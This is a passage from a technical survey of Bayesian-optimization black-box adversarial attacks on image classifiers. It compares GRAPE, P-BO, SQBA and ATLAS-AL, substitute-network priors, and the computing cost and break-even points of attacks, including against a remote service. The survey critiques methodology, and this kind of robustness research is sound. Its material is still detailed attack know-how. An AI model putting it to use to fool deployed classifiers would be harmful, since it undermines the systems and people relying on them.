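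Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025) tried a linear surrogate in *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*. They prove that with a plain linear model, an acquisition function that increases with both mean and variance always chooses a point on the boundary. On two tasks in their experiments, the plain model put every variable at a limit, not just one. It did reasonably well on the lower-dimensional tasks but failed on many others.

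Their solution was to map the inputs onto a sphere before applying the linear kernel:

$$P(\mathbf z)=\frac{1}{\lVert\mathbf z\rVert^2+1}\big(2z_1,\;\dots,\;2z_D,\;\lVert\mathbf z\rVert^2-1\big)$$

Every mapped point has length 1, so the search can't raise its score just by moving outward. With this mapping, the linear surrogate matched the best existing methods on six tasks with 60 to 6,392 variables and 1,000 queries each. Adding terms up to the fifth power made almost no difference. The squared-exponential surrogate predicted evenly spread points better on most tasks, but the models were about equally accurate on the points the optimization chose. Doumont and colleagues suggest that the search stays in a local region where a linear approximation is good enough.

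Only the largest of these six tasks had as few queries per variable as an attack with 200 queries and 972 variables. It allowed 0.16, compared with 0.21 for the attack, while the other five allowed between 1.1 and 17. None of the six was an attack, and the linear model's bias toward corners may be harmless or even useful under an l-infinity limit, where the strongest perturbations tend to lie in corners.

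A linear surrogate can learn something about the gradient even when the query budget is much smaller than the number of variables. Suppose the objective is linear over 972 grid values, its slopes are like random draws from a normal distribution, and the attacker has made 200 random queries. The queries determine the gradient only within a 200-dimensional subspace, which contains about a fifth of the gradient's squared length. The estimated gradient then has a cosine similarity of about 0.45 with the true gradient and the correct sign for about 65% of the grid values. Ilyas and colleagues fooled a classifier on most pictures with only about 60% of the signs correct, although in their attack each pixel value had its own sign.

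### Trust regions

Another way to keep queries informative is to search a smaller region. Shrinking the search box to a tenth of its width cuts the typical distance between two random points in 972 dimensions from 25.5 to 2.5. At a length scale of 1, their covariance rises from about 10⁻²² to 0.06.

TuRBO, which Eriksson and colleagues published in 2019, keeps such a box, called a trust region, centred on the best point so far. It widens the box after successful queries, narrows it after failures, and restarts elsewhere when a search stalls. To choose a query, TuRBO draws a random function from the surrogate and picks the candidate point where that function is highest, a rule called Thompson sampling. In high dimensions, most candidates differ from the best point in only about 20 variables.

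Doumont, Christie and colleagues (2026), in *BO-Arena*, tested whether these measures help once the length scales are right. They replaced TuRBO's Thompson sampling with the logarithm of expected improvement and gave it the growing length-scale prior of Hvarfner and colleagues. This made it the plain method with trust regions, and it did no better than the plain method alone. Sampling candidates near the best point also made no difference to the plain method, though it mattered for the original TuRBO. They suggest that TuRBO needs the help because it can only compare a fixed list of candidates, while the plain method improves its candidates by gradient ascent.

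They also found no compelling evidence that neural-network surrogates beat a well-implemented Gaussian process. Their evidence comes from six tasks, with 20 runs of each method, and the methods ranked in much the same order on every task. On three artificial functions with 100 variables, however, a different method won on each function by a wide margin.

A trust region also makes it harder for an l-infinity attack to flip a value in the best pattern from $+\epsilon$ to $-\epsilon$. If the region extends less than $2\epsilon$ from that value, no single query can make the change. The search has to pass through weaker perturbations, and it moves to them only if they improve the objective.

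### Inferring the gradient from function values

An attacker can also use the surrogate to estimate the gradient at the current perturbation and take a step. A Gaussian process over a function implies one over its slopes, so ordinary queries are enough. With a prior mean of zero, the gradient at $\delta$ has a normal distribution with mean $\mathbf m$ and covariance $S$:

$$\mathbf m=J^\top K^{-1}\mathbf y,\qquad S=H-J^\top K^{-1}J$$

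Each row of $J$ holds the derivatives, with respect to $\delta$, of the covariance between $\delta$ and one earlier query. The matrix $H$ is the gradient's covariance before any query.

In the earlier one-variable example, the attacker had observed −1 at $\delta=-0.5$ and +1 at $\delta=0.5$. At the midpoint, the derivatives of the two covariances are −0.577 and +0.577, and the entries of $K^{-1}\mathbf y$ are −2.10 and +2.10, so the predicted slope is 2 × 2.10 × 0.577, or about 2.42. The variance of the slope falls from 5/3 to 0.27, which gives a standard deviation of 0.52. The surrogate predicts with near certainty that the objective rises to the right, although the attacker has never queried the midpoint.

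*GRAPE* (Suwandi and Yin, 2026) compares four earlier local methods. All four minimize, so descent for them means increasing the attacker's objective. GIBO chooses queries that reduce the total uncertainty of the gradient, then steps along its predicted mean. Most probable descent (MPD) steps in the direction most likely to improve the objective. MINUCB searches a small ball for the point with the lowest predicted value plus a multiple of its uncertainty. NEST-BO estimates curvature as well as slope, so it can take longer steps where the objective curves less. With 784 variables, the curvature matrix has 307,720 distinct entries, far more than a few hundred queries can determine.

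Suppose the predicted slopes for two variables are 2 and 1, with independent errors whose standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. GIBO follows the predicted slopes. MPD divides each slope by its variance, which gives 0.5 and 4, so it moves almost entirely along the second variable. In GRAPE, Suwandi and Yin replace MPD's rule with one that picks the direction with the largest expected gain, counting only the cases in which the objective improves.

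| Method | Direction | Predicted slope | Chance of improving | Expected slope if it improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIBO | (0.89, 0.45) | 2.24 | 89% | 2.61 |
| MPD | (0.12, 0.99) | 1.24 | 99% | 1.26 |
| GRAPE | (0.97, 0.26) | 2.19 | 87% | 2.66 |

MPD gives up almost half of the predicted slope for ten more points of certainty. GRAPE avoids that trade, but in this example its direction is close to GIBO's. If $m$ is the predicted slope along a direction and $s$ its standard deviation, its score is

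$$m+s\,\frac{\varphi(m/s)}{\Phi(m/s)}$$

The score leaves out the probability that the objective improves. In Suwandi and Yin's example, a direction with a 31% chance of improvement scores 0.64 and beats a near-certain gain of 0.01.

### GRAPE on MNIST and CIFAR-10

GRAPE starts with ten random queries and then alternates between two stages.

1. **Refinement.** It makes five queries to sharpen the gradient estimate at the current perturbation $\delta$. For each, it draws 100 random candidates $z$ and queries the one with the highest value of $\lVert\nabla_\delta k_D(\delta,z)\rVert^2/(k_D(z,z)+\sigma^2)$, where $k_D$ is the covariance given all the queries so far. This is exactly how much the query would reduce the gradient's total variance, and it doesn't depend on the answer.
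2. **Progress.** It takes up to 30 steps, each in the direction with the highest score. After every step it clips the perturbation to the limit, queries the classifier and updates the surrogate. It stops early if the best score falls below 0.005.

Suwandi and Yin prove that the chosen direction approaches the steepest one as the uncertainty vanishes. The steepest direction is best under an l2 limit, but their attacks use an l-infinity limit, for which the linear argument favours moving every pixel by the same amount.

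They ran untargeted attacks using the network's raw scores, before they are converted to probabilities. The objective was the gap between the true class's score and the highest score among the other classes, which equals the gap in log-probabilities that Bayes-Attack uses. Each pixel was one variable, giving 784 on MNIST and 1,024 on CIFAR-10. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so each variable presumably changes all three colour channels in the same way. The table gives the average number of queries to the first success over ten runs.

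| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sampling | 1,971 | 3,222 |
| Plain Bayesian optimization, expected improvement | 1,589 | 2,563 |
| The same with the growing length-scale prior | 1,381 | 2,114 |
| TuRBO | 1,143 | 1,239 |
| GIBO | 981 | 1,613 |
| MINUCB | 891 | 1,449 |
| MPD | 827 | 1,338 |
| NEST-BO | 719 | 1,123 |
| GRAPE | 216 | 341 |

GRAPE's reported average speedup of 5.4 is the plain average of its speedups over the eight other methods on the two data sets. Its speedup over the closest competing method, NEST-BO, is 3.3.

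Seven of the eight baselines are Bayesian, and the eighth draws independent points uniformly from the allowed region. These points are weak perturbations because each value is on average only halfway to the limit. Suwandi and Yin did not test any search that keeps improvements, such as Square Attack or an evolutionary attack, so their result does not show whether GRAPE beats random search as Andriushchenko and colleagues use the term.

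The growing length-scale prior, which works well on other tasks, saved only 13% of the queries on MNIST and 18% on CIFAR-10. These results may understate the method's performance, because Suwandi and Yin's shared setup fits the prior variance, which Hvarfner and colleagues fix at 1. Doumont and colleagues warn in *BO-Arena* that similar small changes have weakened the same baseline in other papers, including the NEST-BO paper.

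Step size also affects the comparison with MPD. GRAPE's steps are a tenth of the allowed region's diameter, so about five of them can move every pixel from its original value to the limit. MPD's steps are a tenth as long, so it would need about 50. When Suwandi and Yin gave GRAPE the shorter step on MNIST, it needed 392 queries, which reduced its advantage over MPD from 3.8-fold to 2.1-fold. They don't report MPD with the longer step.

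A further test on MNIST replaced one stage at a time.

| Version | Average queries |
|---|---|
| MPD | 827 |
| MPD with GRAPE's refinement stage | 741 |
| GRAPE with random queries in place of refinement | 371 |
| GRAPE | 216 |

The progress stage matters most, though the step size may account for part of its effect. Refinement gives a surprisingly large gain, from 371 to 216. With 784 variables, 100 random candidates all lie at nearly the same distance from the current perturbation, so the surrogate's predictions for them should be similar unless its fitted length scales differ greatly from pixel to pixel.

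The tests also used an unusually large l-infinity limit on CIFAR-10, 0.2 instead of the customary 0.05. The averages come from only ten runs, and the separate plots of success rate use 50 images per data set. The random-sampling result on MNIST is inconsistent with the stated budget of 2,000 queries. If no run exceeds 2,000 and the average is 1,971, the standard deviation can't be more than about 250, but the paper reports 498.

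Older attacks on coarse grids appear to do as well or better. At the same MNIST limit of 0.3, ADDGP-BO averaged 122 queries on targeted attacks, which are harder, counting each failure as 1,000. Counted the same way, the label-only Bayes attack also averaged about 122 on untargeted attacks, although its surrogate learns nothing about direction. On CIFAR-10 it averaged about 350 at a limit of 0.05, while GRAPE needed 341 at 0.2. These comparisons are rough because the target classifiers differ, but they suggest that searching a coarse grid saves more queries than improving a search over every pixel.

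## Does information from another network help the surrogate?

In the attacks described so far, the surrogate starts each image with no information about where the classifier is weak. Its prior mean is constant, and a few dozen queries reveal little about hundreds of variables. However, an attacker may have a substitute network trained for the same task. Adversarial examples computed for one network often fool another, a property called transferability, so the attacker can use the substitute to decide where to search before making the first query.

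The simplest way to use a substitute network is to compute an adversarial example for it and send that to the target. This takes one query, but if it fails, the attacker has learned almost nothing about what to try next. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) introduced P-RGF, an attack that combines the substitute's gradient with the answers to queries. But a gradient only describes the loss near the current image. *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior* (Cheng, Miao and colleagues, 2024) introduced P-BO (prior-guided Bayesian optimization), which gives the surrogate the substitute's loss over the whole allowed region.

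### The substitute's loss as the prior mean

Let $f$ be the attack objective on the target classifier and $f'$ the same objective on the substitute. The attacker can compute $f'$ at any perturbation without querying the target. P-BO uses it as the mean function of the Gaussian process, which gives this predicted mean:

$$\mu(\delta)=f'(\delta)+\mathbf{k}^\top K^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{y}')$$

The list $\mathbf{y}'$ holds the substitute's values at the perturbations already queried. The Gaussian process therefore models only the difference between the two networks, and the substitute supplies the rest of the prediction. The variance formula hasn't changed, so a good substitute improves the predictions without lowering their predicted variance.

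In the one-variable example, the target returned −1 at $\delta=-0.5$ and +1 at $\delta=0.5$. Suppose the substitute gives −0.8 and +0.8 at those points, 1.5 in the middle and 0.3 at the right-hand edge. Subtracting the substitute's values from the target's at the two queried points leaves −0.2 and +0.2.

| Candidate | Mean, zero prior | Upper confidence bound, zero prior | Mean, substitute as prior | Upper confidence bound, substitute as prior |
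|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.63 | 1.50 | 2.13 |
| 1 | 1.15 | 2.21 | 0.53 | 1.59 |

Instead of going to the edge, the attack with the prior goes to the middle, where the substitute has a peak that the attack could not have found from two queries to the target.

### What the regret bound implies

The regret of a query is how far its objective falls short of the best possible value. For an attack that uses the upper confidence bound, Cheng and colleagues prove that the total regret $R_T$ over $T$ queries satisfies

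$$R_T\;\le\;\lVert f-f'\rVert_k\,\sqrt{\frac{8\,T\,\gamma_T}{\log(1+\eta^{-2})}}$$

Here $\eta^2$ is a noise variance assumed for the proof, and $\gamma_T$ is the most information that $T$ queries could reveal, using the same measure as Hvarfner and colleagues. The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_k$ measures the size of a function under the kernel, and is large for functions that vary sharply over one length scale. The bound is proportional to $\lVert f-f'\rVert_k$, the size of the part of $f$ that the prior does not explain. An ordinary zero-mean surrogate has the same bound with $\lVert f\rVert_k$ in its place.

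The formula also shows why a prior matters most when data are scarce. If the queries are far enough apart to be nearly independent, $\gamma_T$ is about $\tfrac{T}{2}\log(1+\eta^{-2})$ for a prior variance of 1. The bound on the average regret is then $2\lVert f-f'\rVert_k$ for any number of queries, so only a better prior mean can lower it.

The proof assumes that both functions have a finite norm under the kernel, and that the multiplier on the uncertainty equals $\lVert f-f'\rVert_k$. An attacker can't know that value. In the experiments, Cheng and colleagues set the multiplier to 3.

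### When the substitute misleads

A poor substitute can make the bound worse. If both objectives are linear with gradients of length 1, the norm of their difference depends only on the cosine similarity between the gradients. Subtracting the substitute's objective $f'$ then helps only if that similarity exceeds one half. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

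P-BO therefore multiplies the substitute's loss by a coefficient $\lambda$ and uses $\lambda f'$ as the prior mean. The best choice is

$$\lambda^*=\frac{\langle f,f'\rangle_k}{\lVert f'\rVert_k^2},\qquad \lVert f-\lambda^* f'\rVert_k^2=\lVert f\rVert_k^2-\frac{\langle f,f'\rangle_k^2}{\lVert f'\rVert_k^2}$$

where $\langle f,f'\rangle_k$ is the inner product that belongs to the norm. With the best coefficient, the remaining difference is never larger than $f$ itself. For the linear case, $\lambda^*$ equals the cosine similarity.

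| Cosine similarity | Norm with no prior | Norm with $\lambda=1$ | Norm with the best $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.18 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.00 |

The coefficient mainly protects against harm. At a similarity of 0.3, it turns an 18% increase in the norm into a 5% reduction, a small gain.

The attacker doesn't know $f$, so P-BO estimates $\lambda$ and the kernel's settings from the queries by maximizing the marginal likelihood. For a fixed kernel, this amounts to minimizing $(\mathbf{y}-\lambda\mathbf{y}')^\top K^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-\lambda\mathbf{y}')$, the squared norm of the smoothest function that passes through the observed differences. This is a lower bound on the squared norm of $f-\lambda f'$, which passes through the same points, and the bound is loose when there are few queries. In the example it is 0.17 at $\lambda=1$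 and zero at $\lambda=1.25$, because one coefficient can match two opposite answers exactly, whatever the networks do elsewhere. P-BO also rescales the values from both networks to mean zero and standard deviation 1 before each fit, so it doesn't matter if one network produces larger numbers than the other.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Cheng and colleagues ran untargeted, score-based attacks with a budget of 1,000 queries, the first ten of them random. They used a Matérn-5/2 kernel whose length scales start at $\sqrt D$, which keeps distant queries informative. On CIFAR-10 they attacked all 10,000 test images under an l-infinity limit of 8 brightness steps out of 255 (about 0.03). The substitute was WRN-34-10, a wide ResNet. The table shows results against ResNet-50 and gives query counts only for successful attacks.

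| Attack | Uses a substitute | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | no | 94.2% | 206 | 100 |
| Plain Bayesian optimization | no | 99.6% | 83 | 44 |
| P-RGF | yes | 98.4% | 55 | 25 |
| π-BO | yes | 99.9% | 78 | 12 |
| P-BO, coefficient fixed at 1 | yes | 99.9% | 16 | 11 |
| P-BO, adapted coefficient | yes | 100% | 15 | 11 |

P-BO averaged 19 queries against DenseNet-121 and 14 against SENet-18, two other CIFAR-10 networks. Adapting the coefficient made little difference on this data set, except against DenseNet-121, where it cut the average from 25 to 19.

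P-BO's median of 11 queries means that at least half of its successful attacks needed no more than one query after the ten random ones. The coefficient starts at 1, so the substitute mostly determines that query. On those images, P-BO is close to a plain transfer attack preceded by ten random queries. π-BO, an older method, uses a prior belief about where the best point lies, in this case near an adversarial example computed on the substitute. Its median is nearly the same as P-BO's but its average is five times as high, so using the substitute's whole loss seems to help mainly on images where the first query based on the substitute fails.

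Of the two attacks without a substitute network, plain Bayesian optimization clearly beat Square Attack, a random search, although Square Attack had done better than Bayes-Attack on ImageNet at a perturbation limit of 0.05. The tighter limit here leaves fewer images on which a random pattern can fool the classifier, so the surrogate's guidance matters more.

The gain from the prior was larger on targeted attacks, where Cheng and colleagues tried to push each of 100 images into each of the nine wrong classes. Across the three networks, plain Bayesian optimization succeeded on 74% to 83% of attacks, P-RGF on 61% to 72% and P-BO on 97% to 99%. P-BO averaged between 33 and 55 queries, and its median rose above the minimum of 11, so the target network's answers must have contributed.

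### Results on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Cheng and colleagues used 1,000 images and ResNet-152 as the substitute. The targets were Inception-v3, MobileNet-v2 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches instead of sliding small windows over it. Each cell gives the success rate, then the average number of queries, counting each failure as 1,000.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | MobileNet-v2 | ViT-B/16 |
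|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 76.8%, 381 | 97.8%, 115 | 71.0%, 423 |
| Plain Bayesian optimization, full image | 89.2%, 259 | 97.8%, 152 | 77.5%, 395 |
| P-BO, full image | 91.4%, 191 | 98.7%, 107 | 83.6%, 322 |
| P-RGF, reduced search | 80.1%, 354 | 87.5%, 267 | 61.3%, 532 |
| Plain Bayesian optimization, reduced search | 94.1%, 157 | 98.2%, 118 | 86.7%, 280 |
| P-BO, reduced search, coefficient fixed at 1 | 85.4%, 301 | 86.8%, 300 | 67.5%, 484 |
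| P-BO, reduced search, adapted coefficient | 94.4%, 132 | 98.8%, 105 | 88.2%, 249 |
| Substitute's loss alone, reduced search | 39.8%, 624 | 64.8%, 418 | 25.6%, 769 |

The prior helped much less here. With a reduced search dimension, it saved 11% to 16% of the queries. The success rate rose by 0.3 to 1.5 points, which is about what chance would produce with 1,000 images. On two of the three targets, reducing the search dimension, which needs no substitute network, helped plain Bayesian optimization more than the prior did.

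Fixing the coefficient at 1 made P-BO perform much worse than using no prior. Cheng and colleagues found that by the fifth iteration the adapted coefficient had dropped to about 0.4 on ImageNet, compared with 0.8 on CIFAR-10. It was lowest for ViT-B/16, which they attribute to the difference in design between a transformer and the convolutional substitute. Other results in their appendix only partly fit that explanation. When they used Swin Transformer as the substitute, the success rate on ViT-B/16 rose to 90.4%. But it also rose on the two convolutional targets, to 97.6% on Inception-v3 and 99.4% on MobileNet-v2, so Swin Transformer may just be a better substitute in general.

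The last row of the table comes from a version that repeatedly maximizes the substitute's loss without using the target's outputs. On Inception-v3, its successful attacks took a median of two queries, but it failed on 60% of the images within 1,000 queries. P-BO uses ten random queries on every image, including the easy ones. An attacker could combine the two methods by sending the substitute's best guess first, and starting the random queries and the surrogate only if that guess fails.

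It also matters whether the substitute was trained in the same way as the target. Against three CIFAR-10 classifiers trained on adversarial examples as a defence, Cheng and colleagues used substitutes trained in the same way, since an ordinary network is of little use against such targets. P-BO succeeded on 36%, 34% and 27% of the images, compared with 26%, 24% and 20% for plain Bayesian optimization. When they used a defended substitute against the ordinary ResNet-50, P-BO with a fixed coefficient averaged 84 queries, no better than the 83 without a prior. Adapting the coefficient reduced the average to 66.

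They also attacked three image-captioning models, using 120 images and a fourth captioning model as the substitute. An attack succeeded if the caption no longer named the main object. On one of the models, VPGTrans, the prior raised the success rate from 45.8% to 96.7%.

### Guiding a label-only attack without a Gaussian process

The substitute's information doesn't depend on a Gaussian process. The attack of Park, called SQBA, sees only labels and works in four steps.

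1. Compute a perturbation that fools the substitute and add it to the picture. Then halve the distance back toward the original repeatedly, to find the point where the target's label changes.
2. Compute the substitute's gradient at several points between the original picture and the substitute's adversarial example. Choose the gradient that lets the picture move closest to the original while the target still mislabels it.
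3. Step in that direction and search back to the boundary again.
4. When the steps become very short, stop using the substitute. Estimate the direction from the target's labels instead, by averaging random directions with a weight of +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is correct.

Step 2 uses gradients from several points because a useful direction near the boundary is roughly perpendicular to the original perturbation, while the substitute's gradient at the unmodified image is nearly parallel to it. Park found that the gradient was already almost perpendicular to the perturbation about a fifth of the way along it.

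The tests used 1,000 correctly classified images per target and counted an attack as successful if the l2 norm of the perturbation was at most 10% of the image's l2 norm. Images for the ImageNet targets came from 100 of the 1,000 classes. The best competing attack at both budgets was Sign-OPT, which uses no substitute network.

| Target classifier | Substitute | SQBA, 100 queries | Sign-OPT, 100 queries | SQBA, 250 queries | Sign-OPT, 250 queries |
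|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | MobileNet-V2 | 38.4% | 8.5% | 52.1% | 10.5% |
| MobileNet-V2 (CIFAR-10) | ResNet-18 | 72.0% | 26.8% | 83.6% | 32.0% |
| EfficientNet-b3 (ImageNet) | ResNet-18 | 33.8% | 5.5% | 38.2% | 7.5% |
| VGG-16 (ImageNet) | ResNet-18 | 65.5% | 11.4% | 69.2% | 13.6% |

Park describes the success rate as about five times that of the competing attacks. This holds on three of the targets, but on MobileNet-V2 the ratio is about 2.7.

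Biased Boundary Attack, which also uses a substitute, had a success rate of at most 12% at 100 queries. It started from random noise, while SQBA started from an adversarial example for the substitute, so much of SQBA's lead at 100 queries may come from its starting point. The lead nearly disappeared against defended classifiers. With 1,000 queries and an ordinary substitute, SQBA fooled a defended ResNet-18 on 22.5% of images, compared with 22.1% for HopSkipJump, which uses no substitute.

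Using more substitute networks can replace even more of the search. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) uses 20 of them to prepare a sequence of targeted perturbations against another network that the attacker owns. The attacker then sends these to the real target in order until one works. The sequence fooled five of six targets on almost every image. On the sixth, a vision transformer, the success rate rose from 18% to 63% as the attacker sent more of the sequence.

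### Learning a whole set of adversarial inputs

*ATLAS-AL* (Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry, 2026) uses another network to define the search space rather than to set the prior mean. The attack searches the inputs of an image generator, which turns each input (32 numbers in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests) into a picture of a chosen source class. An input counts as adversarial if the target assigns the picture to a chosen wrong class. There is no original picture and no perturbation limit $\epsilon$, and the score doesn't measure whether the picture still looks like the source class.

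Unlike the other attacks, theirs is also meant to help an auditor find as much of the adversarial region as possible and study the failures together. In each round, the method fits a Gaussian process to the scores and corrects it with a second one, trained on the first one's errors at 112 randomly chosen points. It then places four small search boxes. Two cover points where the predicted score is near zero, to locate the edge of the adversarial region, and two cover points that are probably adversarial, to collect examples from the interior.

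The correction matters when there are many variables. On one artificial function with 100 variables and 650 queries, setting aside 50 queries for the correction raised the share of the region that the model recognized from 0.2% to 20%.

Gibson and colleagues tested the method with 650 queries on 20 pairs of source and target classes per classifier.

| Target classifier | Queries to first success, ATLAS | Queries to first success, attack of Ru and colleagues | Adversarial images found, ATLAS | Adversarial images found, SignHunter |
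|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 164 | 36 | 174 | 255 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 83 | 44 | 203 | 307 |
| ImageNet, defended | 162 | 102 | 115 | 195 |

ATLAS needed more queries to find its first adversarial image than the attack of Ru and colleagues, which stops after finding one. It also found fewer adversarial images than SignHunter, but SignHunter's were tightly clustered. The distance from one image to its nearest neighbour, divided by the average distance between all pairs, was at least twice as large for ATLAS as for SignHunter. This variety takes extra queries and doesn't help an attacker who only needs to fool the classifier once.

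### The price of the assumption

P-BO's 15 queries and Square Attack's 206 are not directly comparable, because only the P-BO attacker has a network trained on the same task. P-RGF and π-BO are the fair comparisons, but neither combines a substitute network with a strong random search. *PriSM* does, using a substitute to start an evolutionary search and to direct Square Attack's changes. Comparing PriSM directly with P-BO would show how much the Gaussian process adds when both attacks have the same information. Unequal information also affects the claim by Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Bayesian Adversarial Attack with Transferable Priors*, that their Bayesian attack, BO-ATP, is dozens of times more query-efficient than earlier methods.

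The substitutes in these experiments are also unusually close to their targets. In the image classification tests by Cheng and colleagues and by Park, the substitute and the target were trained on the same data set and shared its list of classes. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* that knowing the target's training data or its number of classes violates the black-box assumption and leads researchers to overestimate how well attacks transfer. P-BO needs the class list because it computes the substitute's loss for the same true class that the target predicts.

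To attack a commercial service with private training images and its own labels, an attacker would first have to find or train a suitable substitute. If the attacker trains it on the service's answers, those queries should also count toward the budget. P-BO's adapted coefficient should limit the damage from a poorly matched substitute, but Cheng and colleagues varied only the substitute's design and training method, not its training data.

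## What does each query cost in computing time, and when is it worth paying?

A Gaussian process saves queries by using more computation between them. Square Attack only repaints a random square at each step, changing at most 7,500 numbers in an ImageNet picture at the usual starting square size. Fitting a Gaussian process takes a similar amount of work after a handful of queries, but the work grows so quickly that an attack with 2,000 queries can take a day or more on one image.

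### The work between two queries

After $n$ queries over $D$ search variables, the computer first calculates the covariance between every pair of queries. This requires computing about $n^2/2$ distances, each a sum over $D$ variables. With 200 queries on the 588-variable grid that Ru and colleagues use for CIFAR-10, the sums contain about 12 million terms in total.

The formulas for the mean, the variance and the marginal likelihood all contain $K^{-1}$. Instead of computing the inverse, programs usually factorize $K$ into $LL^\top$, where $L$ has only zeros above its diagonal. This takes about $n^3/3$ operations, which is 2.7 million for 200 queries, 333 million for 1,000 and 2.7 billion for 2,000. At 200 queries, building $K$ takes more operations than factorizing it, and on the 588-variable grid this remains true up to at least 880 queries.

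Refitting the length scales takes much more computation because each trial setting changes entries throughout $K$, so the computer has to factorize the matrix again each time. If the attack follows the gradient of the marginal likelihood, it also needs the full inverse, which brings the work to about $n^3$ operations per gradient.

The last part is maximizing the acquisition function. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022) analyse this step for a Bayesian attack on text classifiers in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*. Once the computer has factorized $K$, scoring one candidate takes on the order of $n^2$ operations, nearly all of them for the variance, so scoring more than $n/3$ candidates takes more work than the factorization. After 1,000 queries, that threshold is 333 candidates. The plain Bayesian attack that Suwandi and Yin tested scores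 512 random candidates before its optimizer starts.

### Extending an old factorization

As long as the settings stay the same, a new query adds one row and one column to $K$ and leaves the rest alone. The computer can keep the old factor $L$ and add a row to it:

$$L_{\text{new}}=\begin{pmatrix}L&0\\ \boldsymbol\ell^\top&\lambda\end{pmatrix},\qquad \boldsymbol\ell=L^{-1}\mathbf k,\qquad \lambda=\sqrt{k(\delta,\delta)-\boldsymbol\ell^\top\boldsymbol\ell}$$

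In the one-variable example, the first two queries had a covariance of 0.524, so the rows of $L$ are (1, 0) and (0.524, 0.852). The new query at $\delta=1$ has covariances of 0.283 and 0.829 with those queries. This gives $\boldsymbol\ell$ = (0.283, 0.799) and $\lambda$ = 0.53, which is the standard deviation the surrogate predicted at that point. The new row was already computed when the candidate was scored, so adding it to $L$ takes almost no extra work.

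Even computing the new row from scratch takes only about $n^2$ operations, which after 1,000 queries is 1 million instead of 333 million. But this speedup lasts only until the next refit, so an attack's computing time depends mostly on how often it changes its settings and how many settings it tries.

### What Ru and colleagues' schedule adds up to

Ru and colleagues refit the settings every five queries, and each refit starts with a grid of 5,000 trial settings. If each trial needs its own factorization, the grid requires an average of 1,000 factorizations per query. The table assumes a computer that performs 10 billion operations per second.

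| Past queries | Extend the old factor | Factorize again | One refit with 5,000 settings | Time for all refits so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40,000 | 2.7 million | 13 billion | 13 seconds |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 333 million | 1.7 trillion | 2.3 hours |
| 2,000 | 4 million | 2.7 billion | 13 trillion | 37 hours |

Ten times as many queries take 10,000 times as long, because the time per refit grows with the cube of $n$ and there are ten times as many refits. These times are for one image and exclude computing the kernel matrices, running gradient ascent from the five best settings and searching for the next query. A graphics card can run 100 times faster than the assumed computer, which would cut the 37 hours to 22 minutes.

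ADDGP-BO also compares 20 random splits of its variables every 40 queries. Searching the whole grid of settings for each split would raise the total to about 3.4 times the figures above. Evaluating every split with the current settings would add little, since it takes only 20 extra factorizations. Ru and colleagues don't specify which they did.

Bayesian optimization attacks take more computing than most alternatives, especially as the number of queries increases. Their developers acknowledge this and recommend them only where querying the target costs much more than running the attack. The cost of a query can be money, computing or the risk of detection.

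### Measured times

Nobody appears to have published comparable timings for Bayes-Attack, ADDGP-BO or Square Attack. The best available figures come from Suwandi and Yin, who timed GRAPE and competing methods on MNIST with a 16-core processor and an RTX 4090 graphics card. The middle column gives the time taken to fit the surrogate and choose the next query, excluding the query itself.

| Method | Average queries | Computing per query (seconds) | Total time (seconds) |
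|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sampling | 1,971 | none | 51 |
| GRAPE | 216 | 0.41 | 94 |
| MPD | 827 | 0.30 | 251 |
| TuRBO | 1,143 | 0.54 | 620 |
| NEST-BO | 719 | 1.91 | 1,370 |
| Plain Bayesian optimization | 1,589 | 1.14 | 1,810 |

Random sampling needed nine times as many queries as GRAPE but finished in about half the time, because each query to this small network takes only about 0.026 seconds.

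The surrogates' times show little sign of cubic growth with the amount of data. Plain Bayesian optimization took 1.09 seconds per step when choosing prompts for a language model over 200 steps and 128 variables. It took 1.14 seconds on MNIST, with about eight times as much data on average and six times as many variables. On this hardware, the fixed work of running the optimizers probably outweighs the factorizations up to 1,500 queries or so. It would no longer do so with Ru and colleagues' 5,000 trial settings per refit.

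### The break-even point

Let $c$ be the cost of one query and $s$ the cost of the surrogate's computing per query, in the same unit. If the surrogate attack needs $N_s$ queries and a rival with negligible computing needs $N_r$, the surrogate is cheaper when

$$N_s\,(c+s)<N_r\,c\qquad\Longleftrightarrow\qquad \frac{s}{c}<\frac{N_r}{N_s}-1$$

In the MNIST timings, random sampling used 9.1 times as many queries as GRAPE, so GRAPE is faster only if its computing time per query is less than 8.1 times the query time. It was about 16 times the query time, so random sampling finished first. GRAPE would beat random sampling if each query took more than 0.05 seconds, while plain Bayesian optimization would need queries of at least 4.7 seconds to do so. On a remote service that answers in half a second, GRAPE would take a little over three minutes, random sampling more than 16 and plain Bayesian optimization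 more than 43.

The budgets in the next table come from Ru and colleagues, who let the rival attacks run until they matched the best surrogate attack's success rate. The surrogate's computing time is the estimate for their schedule at 10 billion operations per second, averaged over the attack.

| Data set | Surrogate's budget | Rival and its budget | Limit on $s/c$ | Estimated $s$ (seconds) | Query time needed to break even (seconds) |
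|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 890 | GenAttack, 5,141 | 4.8 | 5.9 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 890 | AutoZOOM, 3,880 | 3.4 | 5.9 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet | 1,985 | GenAttack, 4,711 | 1.37 | 65 | 47 |
| ImageNet | 1,985 | AutoZOOM, 19,451 | 8.8 | 65 | 7.4 |

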